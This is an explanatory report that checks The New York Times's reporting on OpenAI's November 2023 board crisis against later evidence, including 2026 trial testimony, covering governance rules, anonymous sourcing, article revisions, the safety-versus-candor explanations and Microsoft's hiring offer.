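# The New York Times's Reporting on the OpenAI Board Crisis of November 2023

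## OpenAI's board and the Times reporters who covered it

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had agreed to leave. A team of technology reporters at The New York Times covered the story until March 2024, relying heavily on unnamed sources. Readers can now check much of that reporting against sworn testimony about the firing, which former directors and executives gave in May 2026 in Musk v. Altman, a case that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought in federal court in Oakland.

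### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its certificate of incorporation, part of OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for the State of California, includes the sentence "The corporation is not organized for the private gain of any person." By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they thought a plain nonprofit could raise. They created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board kept control of the company.

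OpenAI (2019) said that investors and employees could earn a capped return, up to 100 times the investment for the first round, and that everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. They signed agreements that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. OpenAI put this warning in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork.

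Microsoft invested on these terms, starting with $1 billion and raising the figure to $13 billion by the time of the firing. Times reporters described the larger sum in November as money Microsoft "has invested" and in December as money it "had committed". The second wording is more cautious, since committed money may not have been paid yet. In return, Microsoft got a capped share of future profits but, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?* points out, no seat on the nonprofit's board.

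OpenAI's investors could not vote out its directors the way shareholders in an ordinary company can, as Fortune (2023) explained on the Monday after the firing. Nor did the directors owe them a profit. The directors' fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for the good of someone or something other than themselves, was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do whatever a human mind can, benefits everyone. The Charter declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024), a law firm's analysis, notes that directors of a nonprofit corporation must also perform the usual duties of directors, and suggests that the combination may have complicated the decision to fire Altman.

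The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* called OpenAI's board "answerable only to itself", which is nearly right. No investor, employee or customer could remove a director, and the public could not sue the board. But state attorneys general could enforce its duty to the charitable purpose, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring.

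Accounts differ on whether directors could own part of the company. Fortune, in another article that Monday, reported that none of them could hold a financial interest. OpenAI's 2019 rule allowed a minority of directors to hold stakes but barred those directors from voting where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. In its announcement of the firing (OpenAI, 2023), the board stated only that the independent directors held no equity, which is consistent with the 2019 rule.

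### How four votes were enough

Under the bylaws of January 4, 2016, OpenAI's directors were also the nonprofit's only members. Members of a nonprofit elect and remove directors, roughly as shareholders do in a company, so OpenAI's directors elected and removed one another. They could remove a director at any time, with or without cause, by written consent without a meeting or prior notice, if those who signed had as many votes as a full meeting would have required. A majority could therefore remove a director without telling that director first.

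Removing the chief executive from his job was a separate act under stricter rules, because the directors had to act as a board to remove an officer. A special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director if the notice was given by phone or electronically, and acting without a meeting required the directors' unanimous consent. A majority that wanted secrecy could first use its power as members to remove Altman and any director likely to side with him, and the remaining directors could then consent unanimously. The announcement of November 17 is consistent with that sequence but doesn't prove it. Altman lost his board seat as well as his job, and the announcement listed only four remaining directors. OpenAI may also have amended the bylaws after filing them in 2017.

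Six people sat on the board before the vote. Three had helped found OpenAI and worked there: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Tasha McCauley was an adjunct senior management scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, and Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. D'Angelo and McCauley had been directors since at least March 2019, and Toner joined later. The Times linked McCauley and Toner to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to the risk that AI will destroy humanity.

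Earlier in 2023 the board had nine members. The investor Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and the former Republican congressman Will Hurd left that year. OpenAI began listing its directors on its website only in July, after the three had left, according to *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a news article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

Before those departures, the board had nine members, and a majority was five. Altman's opponents, Sutskever and the three independent directors, had four votes, so they would have had to win over Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. On a board of six, four votes were the smallest possible majority, so Altman would have stayed if any one of the four had held back. The three seats were still empty in November because Altman and other directors could not agree on who should fill them.

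The rules are different today. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit that must also pursue a stated mission. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and can replace its directors at any time, and Microsoft holds roughly 27%. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a summary of evidence from the 2026 trial in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, reports that firing the chief executive now requires a two-thirds vote of the company's nonemployee directors. The newsletter is a weak source for a legal rule, but it attributes the rule to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as Musk's expert.

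The dates below follow *Inside OpenAI's Crisis Over the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Mickle, Metz and colleagues, 2023), the Times's longest article on the crisis.

| Date (2023) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, November 16 | Four directors vote on a video call to dismiss Altman. |
| Friday, November 17 | They tell Altman and announce the firing. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. Brockman quits. |
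| Saturday, November 18 | Altman's supporters gather at his house. The board begins to consider taking him back. |
| Sunday, November 19 | Talks fail, and the board names Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief. Near midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posts that he is hiring Altman and Brockman. |
| Monday, November 20 | Most of the staff, Sutskever included, have signed the employee letter, which threatens a move to Microsoft unless the board resigns. |
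| Tuesday, November 21 | Altman and the board reach a deal. He returns as chief executive without a board seat. D'Angelo stays, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers join him. |

### The reporters and their articles

Four reporters wrote that long article, but only Cade Metz mainly covered AI. He had come to the Times from Wired and also covered robotics and driverless cars. Tripp Mickle mainly covered Apple. In an interview excerpted the following summer in *How NYT's Mickle approaches the Apple beat* (Roush, 2024), he said he now also covered Nvidia and wrote an "occasional story" on the business of AI. Mike Isaac covered Facebook and Silicon Valley more broadly, and his earlier coverage of Uber had won a Gerald Loeb Award, a prize for business journalism. Karen Weise worked from Seattle, where the paper had hired her to cover Amazon and Microsoft. This mix of beats probably helped, because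 after the first day the story was as much about Microsoft and Altman's friends in the industry as about AI research.

The main articles, by date:

- **November 17:** *OpenAI's Board Pushes Out Sam Altman, Its High-Profile C.E.O* (2023), the news of the firing, built around the board's announcement.
- **November 18:** *The Fear and Tension That Led to Sam Altman's Ouster at OpenAI*, the first long attempt at an explanation. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald carried a syndicated copy.
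- **November 20:** several pieces, among them one on Nadella and Altman, a profile of Shear and the text of the employee letter.
- **November 21:** *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*.
- **November 22:** the report of Altman's return.
- **December 9:** *Inside OpenAI's Crisis*, the December reconstruction, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also printed.
- **March 7, 2024:** *Key OpenAI Executive Played a Pivotal Role in Sam Altman's Ouster*, about Murati.

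An explainer for readers who had lost the thread, which the paper first put online on November 19, ran alongside these.

### What "people familiar with his thinking" can mean

Most of the inside information in these articles is attributed to unnamed people, who are described only by how they know it. A typical example appears near the top of the November 18 article, which Deccan Herald ran as *The fear and tension that led to Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI*. The reporters wrote that Sutskever had come to fear that the company was building something dangerous and thought Altman took the risk too lightly, "according to three people familiar with his thinking". In the next sentence, they wrote that he also resented a diminished role in the company, and attributed this to "two of the people".

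The attribution gives the number of sources and shows that one of them either did not know about the resentment or would not confirm it. It also shows that the reporters thought these people were in a position to know. It leaves open whether Sutskever confided in them or they heard it from a colleague, and whether they sided with him or with Altman. Three people who heard the same story from one executive amount to one source. The article had no on-the-record comment from Altman or any of the four directors who had voted, because the reporters could not reach any of them that Saturday.

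A reader who sees a phrase like "two people familiar with the board's deliberations" can infer that at least two people talked, and that the paper believed they had some access to what the directors discussed. Those people could be directors, but they could also be lawyers, advisers, or executives whom a director had briefed afterwards. A third person could also have told the reporters something different.

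Documents are stronger evidence because their wording is fixed and someone else can later produce them. The same article quotes a message to employees, "viewed by The New York Times", that said Altman's removal had nothing to do with "malfeasance". Readers still don't learn who passed the message on, or why.

In the December reconstruction, Mickle and colleagues credit much of the account to interviews with more than 25 people, but they narrate whole scenes without attributing them individually. In the opening scene, Altman joins a video call, learns that he has been fired, widens his eyes and asks, "How can I help?" Five people were on that call. The number of interviews shows how much effort went into the article, but gives little indication of how many of those five described the moment or whether their accounts agreed.

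### One headline, many texts

Anyone citing what the Times reported that week should also say when, because its articles could change after publication. The New York Times' explainer *What Happened in the World of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) changed 17 times, according to NewsSniffer, a site that logs revisions to news articles. The two versions NewsSniffer shows side by side date from Monday, November 20, about an hour apart. Both read as though the story were over, with OpenAI "in the end" turning down the appeals to bring Altman back and Microsoft hiring him.

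A copy from later in the week, bylined Koblin, Granville and Karaian (2023), has the same headline but ends with Altman back at OpenAI. Monday's copy reported that Nadella "had hired" Altman, but this one reports only that he "intended to hire" him. It also gives a higher number of signatories to the employee letter and adds a passage on the Toner paper, the Georgetown report that Altman disliked. These are ordinary updates, and most of them made the article more accurate.

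A more important cut was Shear's statement, in Monday's explainer, that the board had not removed Altman over any particular disagreement on safety. The later version keeps the passage in which Sutskever "was said to be growing alarmed" about the technology's risks, so someone who read only that version got the safety explanation without the best evidence against it then in print. The sourcing had also become vaguer since November 18, when the Times cited "three people familiar with his thinking."

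### The paper's lawsuit against OpenAI

In 2023, while its reporters were covering OpenAI, the Times negotiated with the company over a license for its articles, but the two did not reach an agreement. On December 27, eighteen days after publishing its reconstruction of the board crisis, the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement over the use of its journalism to build ChatGPT.

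In March 2025 a judge narrowed the Times's copyright case against OpenAI but let it go forward, according to OPB's *Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025). OpenAI cites a further order, of August 6, 2026, that dismissed more claims. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of five news organizations each asked Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, for summary judgment, a ruling on the central questions without a trial. OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, according to the summary of PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The main dispute is over fair use, the US legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The federal government has sided with the companies on fair use, according to Law360's *DOJ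 Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. At the start of November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a decision, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

The lawsuit gives the Times a financial interest in a dispute with a company it covers, and readers should know that. But the lawsuit is not evidence that the coverage was slanted. Evidence would be something like an editor's instruction to slant it, or a run of errors that all hurt the same side, and the sworn testimony of 2026 makes it possible to look for such errors. The Times also published everything on the list above before it sued, except the article of March 7, 2024.

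## The firing and the first explanation, November 17 and 18

Cade Metz's article on the Friday of the firing, *OpenAI's Board Pushes Out Sam Altman, Its High-Profile C.E.O*, cites no unnamed sources. Metz worked from the board's announcement, posts on X by Altman and Brockman, and Altman's public appearances. In its announcement, the board said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and named Mira Murati interim chief executive. Brockman's post gave the order of events: the directors called Altman to a video meeting at noon and fired him at once, then told Brockman minutes later. Brockman chaired the board but had not been at the meeting, so his account was second-hand. He quit that evening.

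Metz wrote that it was "not immediately clear what had led to the board's decision", but his article showed how sudden the firing looked from outside. On Thursday Altman had appeared at a business summit in San Francisco with executives from Meta and Google, and that evening he told an audience in Oakland that OpenAI would keep working alongside artists. Mickle and colleagues reported in December that the four directors had already voted to remove him by then.

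Saying that a chief executive was "not consistently candid" is close to calling him a liar, and boards rarely talk that way in public. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023), a post on a technology blog, called the statement "absolutely scathing" by corporate standards and noted widespread speculation about a scandal. The directors gave no example of what Altman had been less than candid about, which left other people to explain the firing. According to Mickle and colleagues, OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said.

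### Saturday's explanation and who supplied it

Metz offered an explanation a day later. *The Fear and Tension That Led to Sam Altman's Ouster at OpenAI* presented the firing as the moment when a "conflict between fast growth and A.I. safety" became clear. The table lists the article's main claims, all of which appear in the long extract in The News, a Pakistani newspaper.

| Claim in the November 18 article | Stated source |
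|---|---|
| Sutskever increasingly feared the technology and thought Altman paid the danger too little attention. | Three people familiar with his thinking |
| Sutskever objected to his diminished role. | Two of those three |
| OpenAI had promoted Jakub Pachocki, who helped oversee the GPT-4 model, from a post below Sutskever to one alongside him. | Two people familiar with the matter |
| Sutskever fired Altman by reading a script that closely resembled the public announcement. | One person familiar with the matter |
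| Altman flew to the Middle East in late September to meet investors. | Two people familiar with the matter |
| McCauley and Toner had ties to effective altruism and the related Rationalist movement. | None |
| Sutskever was "increasingly aligned" with the beliefs of those movements. | None |
| Sutskever led the four directors. | None |
| The firing came out of a conflict between growth and safety. | None |

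Metz's best-sourced claim is about Sutskever's fears, for which he had three sources. He used one director's fears to reach a conclusion about a vote that needed four directors. His other evidence is thin. He quoted Sutskever wondering on a November 2 podcast what computers "much smarter than people" would do, but the quoted words are not about Altman. Metz also wrote that Altman "was open to those concerns" while wanting to stay ahead of larger competitors, which is a milder disagreement than the headline suggests.

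Three days later the Times gave a different account of Sutskever's role. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Metz, Mickle and Isaac wrote that he "did the unexpected" and sided with the directors who wanted Altman out, shortly after he and other senior leaders had discussed removing Toner. They attributed this to two people familiar with the board's deliberations. Their account made it less clear that he had led the effort. Later evidence, including a long dossier he compiled on Altman, shows that Sutskever did play a large part. But if the independent directors had their own reasons, his fears explain only his own vote.

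The claim about Sutskever's diminished role has held up better. In December, Mickle and colleagues dated the promotion to October and reported that Sutskever saw it as a slight. Two people told them he had told several directors he might quit. His lawyer called the claim that he had threatened to quit "categorically false", which doesn't address whether he felt slighted.

Metz described effective altruism loosely. He wrote that the vote showed the reach of "a philosophical movement devoted to the fear of A.I.", mistaking one concern of some effective altruists for the whole movement. The Columbia Journalism Review newsletter *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) noted that some followers try to earn as much as they can in order to give it away. In Metz's defense, worry about AI was the part of the movement that mattered to this story, and he never wrote that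 McCauley or Toner voted as they did because of their ties to the movement. But he mentioned those ties next to the vote without explaining what they were, and left readers to connect the two. He reported no such ties for D'Angelo, whose vote was just as necessary.

Metz also wrote that Altman "transformed OpenAI into a for-profit company in 2018", but the board's announcement, published by OpenAI the day before, dates the restructuring to 2019. According to the December reconstruction, Altman created the for-profit subsidiary after becoming chief executive that year. "Transformed" is also too strong, because the nonprofit stayed in control, as Metz explained a few sentences later.

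### The evidence against a safety motive

Metz's own article contained the first denial of the safety explanation. Citing a message the Times had viewed, he reported that OpenAI had told its employees on Saturday morning that the firing was not prompted by "malfeasance" or by the company's safety, financial, business, security or privacy practices. He also quoted a memo in which Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sympathized with the staff's confusion. The full text in Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) shows that the message and the memo were the same document. It also includes Lightcap's alternative explanation, which copies of the Times article lack: "This was a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board."

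Lightcap's account should not be treated as conclusive. He was not a director, the firing had surprised him, and he was passing on what he had gathered from several conversations with the board. He also had to calm a worried staff and had good reason to tell them that the products were safe.

The directors' memo to staff is better evidence. All four directors signed it, and they sent it on Sunday night, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023), a licensed copy of a Times report. They wrote that Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company "in the manner it was mandated to do". Again they cited no incident. The memo is evidence against the explanation that the firing came from a quarrel over speed. It is weaker evidence against safety being involved, because the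 directors' mandate was to see that advanced AI benefited humanity, which included supervising the company's safety work.

A few hours later, at about one in the morning, Emmett Shear, the new interim chief executive, posted a statement on X. Shear (2023) said that he had checked the reasons for the firing before taking the job. "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety," he wrote, and its reasoning was "completely different from that". The word "specific" leaves open a more general unease about safety, but "completely different" mostly rules that out. Shear had argued publicly for developing AI slowly and safely, so he would probably have sympathized with a safety motive if the directors had given him one. But he was also trying to calm a company in revolt, and he added that he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

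The most thorough inquiry came from the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of OpenAI's new board hired in December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published the following March, the firing resulted from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concern about product safety, security, OpenAI's finances or "the pace of development". WilmerHale found that the directors had the authority to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

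OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review contradicts Metz's explanation more directly than anything else said about the firing, since it rules out both safety and pace by name. But OpenAI published only a few paragraphs of conclusions, without the evidence behind them, on the same day that its board declared full confidence in Altman. The findings also fit together awkwardly. WilmerHale judged that the board's announcement, which described "a deliberative review process", had accurately stated the board's decision and reasons, yet it found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable and without a full inquiry.

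Other outlets reported similar reasons. BNN Bloomberg (2023), citing several people familiar with the board's thinking, reported in December that the directors had spent months weighing Altman's "strategic maneuvering" and a perceived lack of transparency. That month Toner, the witness most likely to cite safety, told The Wall Street Journal that the reason was a lack of trust and not safety, according to Kanebridge News' copy of the interview, *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*.

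### The disputed safety approvals

Safety later came back into the story through specific allegations about what Altman had told the board. In May 2024 Toner gave her first long interview about the firing, to the podcast The TED AI Show. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) reported her saying that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. She rejected the theory that a technical advance had frightened the directors, but one of her examples of Altman's conduct was that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

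*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from a 2025 book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. According to the summary, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

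The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who left to found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some of the alleged deceptions concerned safety.

Murati later testified under oath, in a deposition played at the 2026 trial, that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Her testimony is strong evidence of what Altman said to her, but weaker evidence of why four other people fired him. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej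 Times) reports her more general worry that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person "completely the opposite".

The India test has a closer link to the firing. A TechCrunch report on the trial, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, listed it among the red flags that led to the board's decision. McCauley testified that Altman had not been forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," as California Insider reported, and he spoke of "misunderstandings".

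If the directors' version is right, Altman was not honest with the board about safety in these cases. If he reported three approvals when there was one, the board had reason to distrust him, whether or not the other two changes were dangerous. A part-time board that learns about safety reviews mainly from the chief executive can't oversee them if it doesn't believe him. Toner said in 2024 that all four directors had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

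This fits most of the evidence on both sides, but it differs from Metz's November 18 account, in which the directors wanted caution and Altman wanted growth. Toner and McCauley don't describe trying to stop a product or delay a launch. They would probably have kept a chief executive who moved just as fast but told them the truth, though nobody can test that. WilmerHale's finding is harder to reconcile with this explanation, because directors who learn that a model has skipped its safety review would normally worry about the product too. The published summary is too short to show how the firm separated the two concerns.

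The Times's own reporting came to put more emphasis on Altman's honesty. By November 21, Metz, Mickle and Isaac were reporting that Sutskever thought Altman was not always honest with the board, and they mentioned the tension between expansion and safety only after that. In December, Mickle and colleagues wrote that the four directors "believed Altman had been dishonest". They kept a version of the earlier explanation, citing two people who said some directors thought ChatGPT's success was at odds with building safe AI. The directors may well have thought so, but that doesn't mean it was why they fired Altman.

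### Toner's remark about destroying the company

On the afternoon of the firing, OpenAI's executives confronted the directors on a video call. Metz and colleagues described the exchange on November 21, citing three people who were on the call. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the board was endangering the company and violating its responsibilities. Toner disagreed. She said that the board's mission was to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity, and that if the company was destroyed, that could be consistent with the mission. Her remark about the company's destruction did more than any other to sustain the safety explanation. The reporters added that, in the board's view, OpenAI would be stronger without Altman.

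On December 9, Mickle and colleagues quoted Toner directly, where the Times had paraphrased her in November: "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." They also quoted Kwon as saying, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die," which they credited to two people with knowledge of the meeting. They gave no separate source for Toner's reply and left out the board's view that OpenAI would be stronger. The December version looks more exact than the November one, but its stated sourcing is weaker, since people with knowledge of a meeting may not have attended it.

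By then many people had learned of the remark from the employee letter of November 20. CJR's newsletter, citing the letter, explained that destroying the company would in theory stop anyone there from building a dangerous AI. Neither Times article attributes that reasoning to Toner, but it came easily to anyone who already saw her as the director who wanted to slow AI down. The journalist Casey Newton had once asked her whether she would really use the board's power to halt OpenAI's work on artificial general intelligence, and she had demurred. He wrote in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that he never got his answer "until this weekend".

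Toner has since explained the remark as a reply to a threat. Fortune (2023), drawing on her December interview with The Wall Street Journal, reported that an OpenAI lawyer had told her that the firing might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she didn't resign at once. She called this an intimidation tactic, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI," says Helen Toner*. Toner did not name the lawyer, but the Times attributed the same argument to Kwon, so both accounts may describe the same exchange.

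Toner's answer correctly described the directors' duty. That duty was to the mission, and the OpenAI Charter says that OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve it. But it was a poor answer to give executives who were deciding whether to quit. Although Toner had an obvious interest in a kinder reading of her answer by December, the directors' behavior supports that reading. At about eight the next morning, according to Mickle and colleagues, D'Angelo and McCauley called Altman and asked him to help stabilize the company.

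## The talks, Microsoft's offer, the employee letter and Altman's return, November 18 to 22

The Saturday morning call from D'Angelo and McCauley began four days of bargaining. Mickle and colleagues reported that the call took place just before eight, and text messages from Musk's lawsuit support that timing. According to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, Nadella asked Altman at 7:42 a.m. whether he was free to talk. Altman was already speaking with the board, so Nadella asked him to phone afterwards and added, "I have one idea."

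The Times reported the talks the same day. In *Sam Altman is said to be discussing return to OpenAI*, Metz, Isaac and Erin Griffith cited two people as sources for the talks and acknowledged that The Verge, a technology site, had reported them first. Six people told them that investors and Altman's supporters were pressing the directors to take him back. Only one said that Microsoft was leading the campaign.

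Nadella has since denied under oath that he demanded Altman's reinstatement, as Atkins reported in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (2026). But in a text to Murati during Sunday's talks, Altman wrote that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that the arrangement D'Angelo was trying to persuade the other directors to accept "doesn't work". By Altman's account, Nadella was helping to decide which terms were acceptable, though he may never have demanded the reinstatement.

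### Microsoft's short notice

Microsoft had almost no warning of the firing, though the Times slightly misstated how much it had. On Saturday, Metz and colleagues wrote that "many" of OpenAI's investors, a group that included Microsoft, learned of it a minute before the announcement or after it. By Monday, The New York Times had dropped the "many" from its explainer and specifically named Microsoft among the investors who had found out in that last minute or later.

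In December, Mickle and colleagues reported in more detail that Murati phoned Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, while the directors were firing Altman and told him the announcement was minutes away. According to documents GeekWire reviewed, she warned him a little earlier, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. The directors had told Murati the night before. Scott wrote to colleagues that she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck".

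Scott had someone fetch Nadella from a meeting. Nadella called Murati, who couldn't explain the decision, and then D'Angelo. Asked whether Altman had done anything nefarious, D'Angelo said "No" but otherwise spoke in generalities. Nadella gave a similar account in court in May 2026. He testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors and suspected "jealousies", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The similarity is reassuring, but the testimony isn't independent confirmation if the Times got the story from Nadella or his staff.

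D'Angelo's "no" was honest, but it probably hurt the board a good deal, because it gave Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, no reason to distance himself from Altman. By Saturday, Mickle and colleagues reported, Nadella was confident that there had been no malfeasance and was backing Altman's return. His "one idea" was that Altman could work for Microsoft.

The court documents show that Microsoft was already acting on that idea by Saturday night. At 8:25 p.m. Nadella forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who said the company was ready to create a new subsidiary. The lawyers had prepared papers for Microsoft RAI Inc. to file as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Altman replied, "kk." When Nadella made the offer public more than a day later, the Times called it a "head-spinning development". In December its reporters traced the proposal back to Saturday, but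 their account did not mention the subsidiary.

### Sunday: the deadline, Shear and the midnight post

Altman's supporters were meanwhile working from his house in San Francisco to get him reinstated. According to Mickle and colleagues, more than two dozen came on Saturday and set up laptops in his kitchen. Murati, who had earlier raised concerns about Altman with the board, joined them and told the directors she could no longer serve as interim chief executive. Altman posted "i love openai employees so much" on X, and dozens of employees replied with colored hearts.

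The directors were willing to consider Altman's return but wanted new colleagues who could control him. They suggested Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, whom everyone accepted. They also began looking for another interim chief executive in case the talks failed.

On Sunday Altman and his allies told the directors to resign by 10 a.m. or everyone would leave. He went to OpenAI's office for the announcement of his return. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo spent the day in online meetings from their homes. Altman's side proposed replacements including Penny Pritzker, a former commerce secretary, and Diane Greene, who founded the software company VMware. The two sides could not agree on the replacements, on whether Altman should get his board seat back, or on whether a law firm should review his leadership.

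Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts in about 14 hours, beginning on Sunday. When Altman asked whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", she answered, "Sam this is very bad." Fortune (2026) reported that the exchange had become a popular joke online during the trial. Altman also asked to join the directors' meeting, and Murati told him they didn't want him there. The texts support the Times's December account of a breakdown on Sunday. They also show that Murati was passing Altman news of the directors' mood while she still held his job.

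That evening the directors told her that Shear would replace her. In a memo to staff, they called their decision to remove Altman "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". DW's *Ousted OpenAI chief Sam Altman to join Microsoft* quotes this line from the Times. Shear called a staff meeting, but employees answered the invitation with middle-finger emojis and only about a dozen attended.

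Just before midnight, Nadella posted that he was bringing Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues to Microsoft to run "a new advanced AI research team". In the full text, which he also published as *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), Nadella politely welcomed Shear. Two days earlier, he had pledged his commitment to "Mira and the team".

The Times treated the hiring as complete. It ran the headline *Microsoft Hires Sam Altman Hours After OpenAI Rejects His Return*, and on Monday it wrote that several key OpenAI employees "have already joined" the new Microsoft subsidiary. That was a reasonable reading of the post, and Altman later wrote that he had decided on Sunday evening to join. But he never started the job, so in hindsight "has agreed to join" would have been more accurate than "hires".

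### Why the offer gave the staff's threat force

The directors had already stayed on past two ultimatums without a mass exit of staff. On Friday OpenAI's executives had told them to resign that night or lose the whole team, and on Sunday Altman's side had set the 10 a.m. deadline.

Quitting would have been expensive for employees because their equity had not fully vested, and a funding offer led by the investment firm Thrive Capital valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. Microsoft's offer removed much of that cost. Employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, as Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in *OpenAI Staff Threatens Exodus, Jeopardizing Company’s Future*. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of hiring the team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match pay and unvested equity. Atkins reports that Nadella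 acknowledged on the stand that he had offered up to $29 billion.

The offer also gave the directors less reason to hold out. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology under a long-term agreement, and it had the computers to develop that technology further. If the staff moved, the directors would control a nearly empty company while the same people did the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could stop them. For directors whose duty was to the mission, that was a worse result than taking Altman back with conditions.

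Toner described the effect in much the same way at the trial, testifying that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" and "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She has an interest in attributing the board's defeat to Microsoft rather than to the board's own mistakes. But the order of events supports her, since only the third threat worked and Microsoft's public offer was the main thing that had changed.

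Nadella described the offer as a defensive move. He feared that employees would found a rival or go to Google or Musk's xAI, and told the court, "We wanted to hang on to the band." In his deposition he called the hiring "definitely not my preferred thing". He may well have meant it, because Microsoft already had most of what it wanted from OpenAI without a $25 billion bill. But his motive doesn't change the effect Toner described.

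The staff might have won without Microsoft. Metz and colleagues had reported on Saturday that OpenAI's investors were ready to fund a new company under Altman. But a start-up would have needed months to find computers and build a model, and employees would have been trading shares in an $80 billion company for shares in one that had no product yet.

The threat also worried OpenAI's customers. Gaurav Oberoi, the founder of the contracts software company Lexion, told the Times that Lexion would build parallel features on the models of OpenAI's rival Anthropic so that it could "switch quickly if need be".

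Mickle and colleagues reported that a frightened employee phoned D'Angelo at 4:30 on Monday morning and told him the company would collapse unless he left the board within 30 minutes, and that D'Angelo hung up. The reporters name no source for the call, which involved only two people, and they describe it from D'Angelo's side.

### How many employees signed

The letter demanded that the directors resign and bring Altman back. The Times printed several different figures for the number of signatories.

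| Where the figure appeared | Signed | Total staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer, Monday | More than 550 | 700 | About 79% |
| News article, Monday | More than 700 | 770 | About 91% |
| Explainer, after Altman's return | "Almost all" | Nearly 800 | Not given |
| Final count | 745 | 770 | About 97% |

Most of the rise in signatures came from employees who kept signing through the day. The staff total changed because the reporters replaced the round figure of 700 with a more accurate 770, which a later editor rounded up. Since 550 is about 71 percent of 770, the first report overstated the share of employees who had signed by then, though its count of signatures was sound. That count was also the only one of the three Times figures with a stated source, "three people who viewed the letter".

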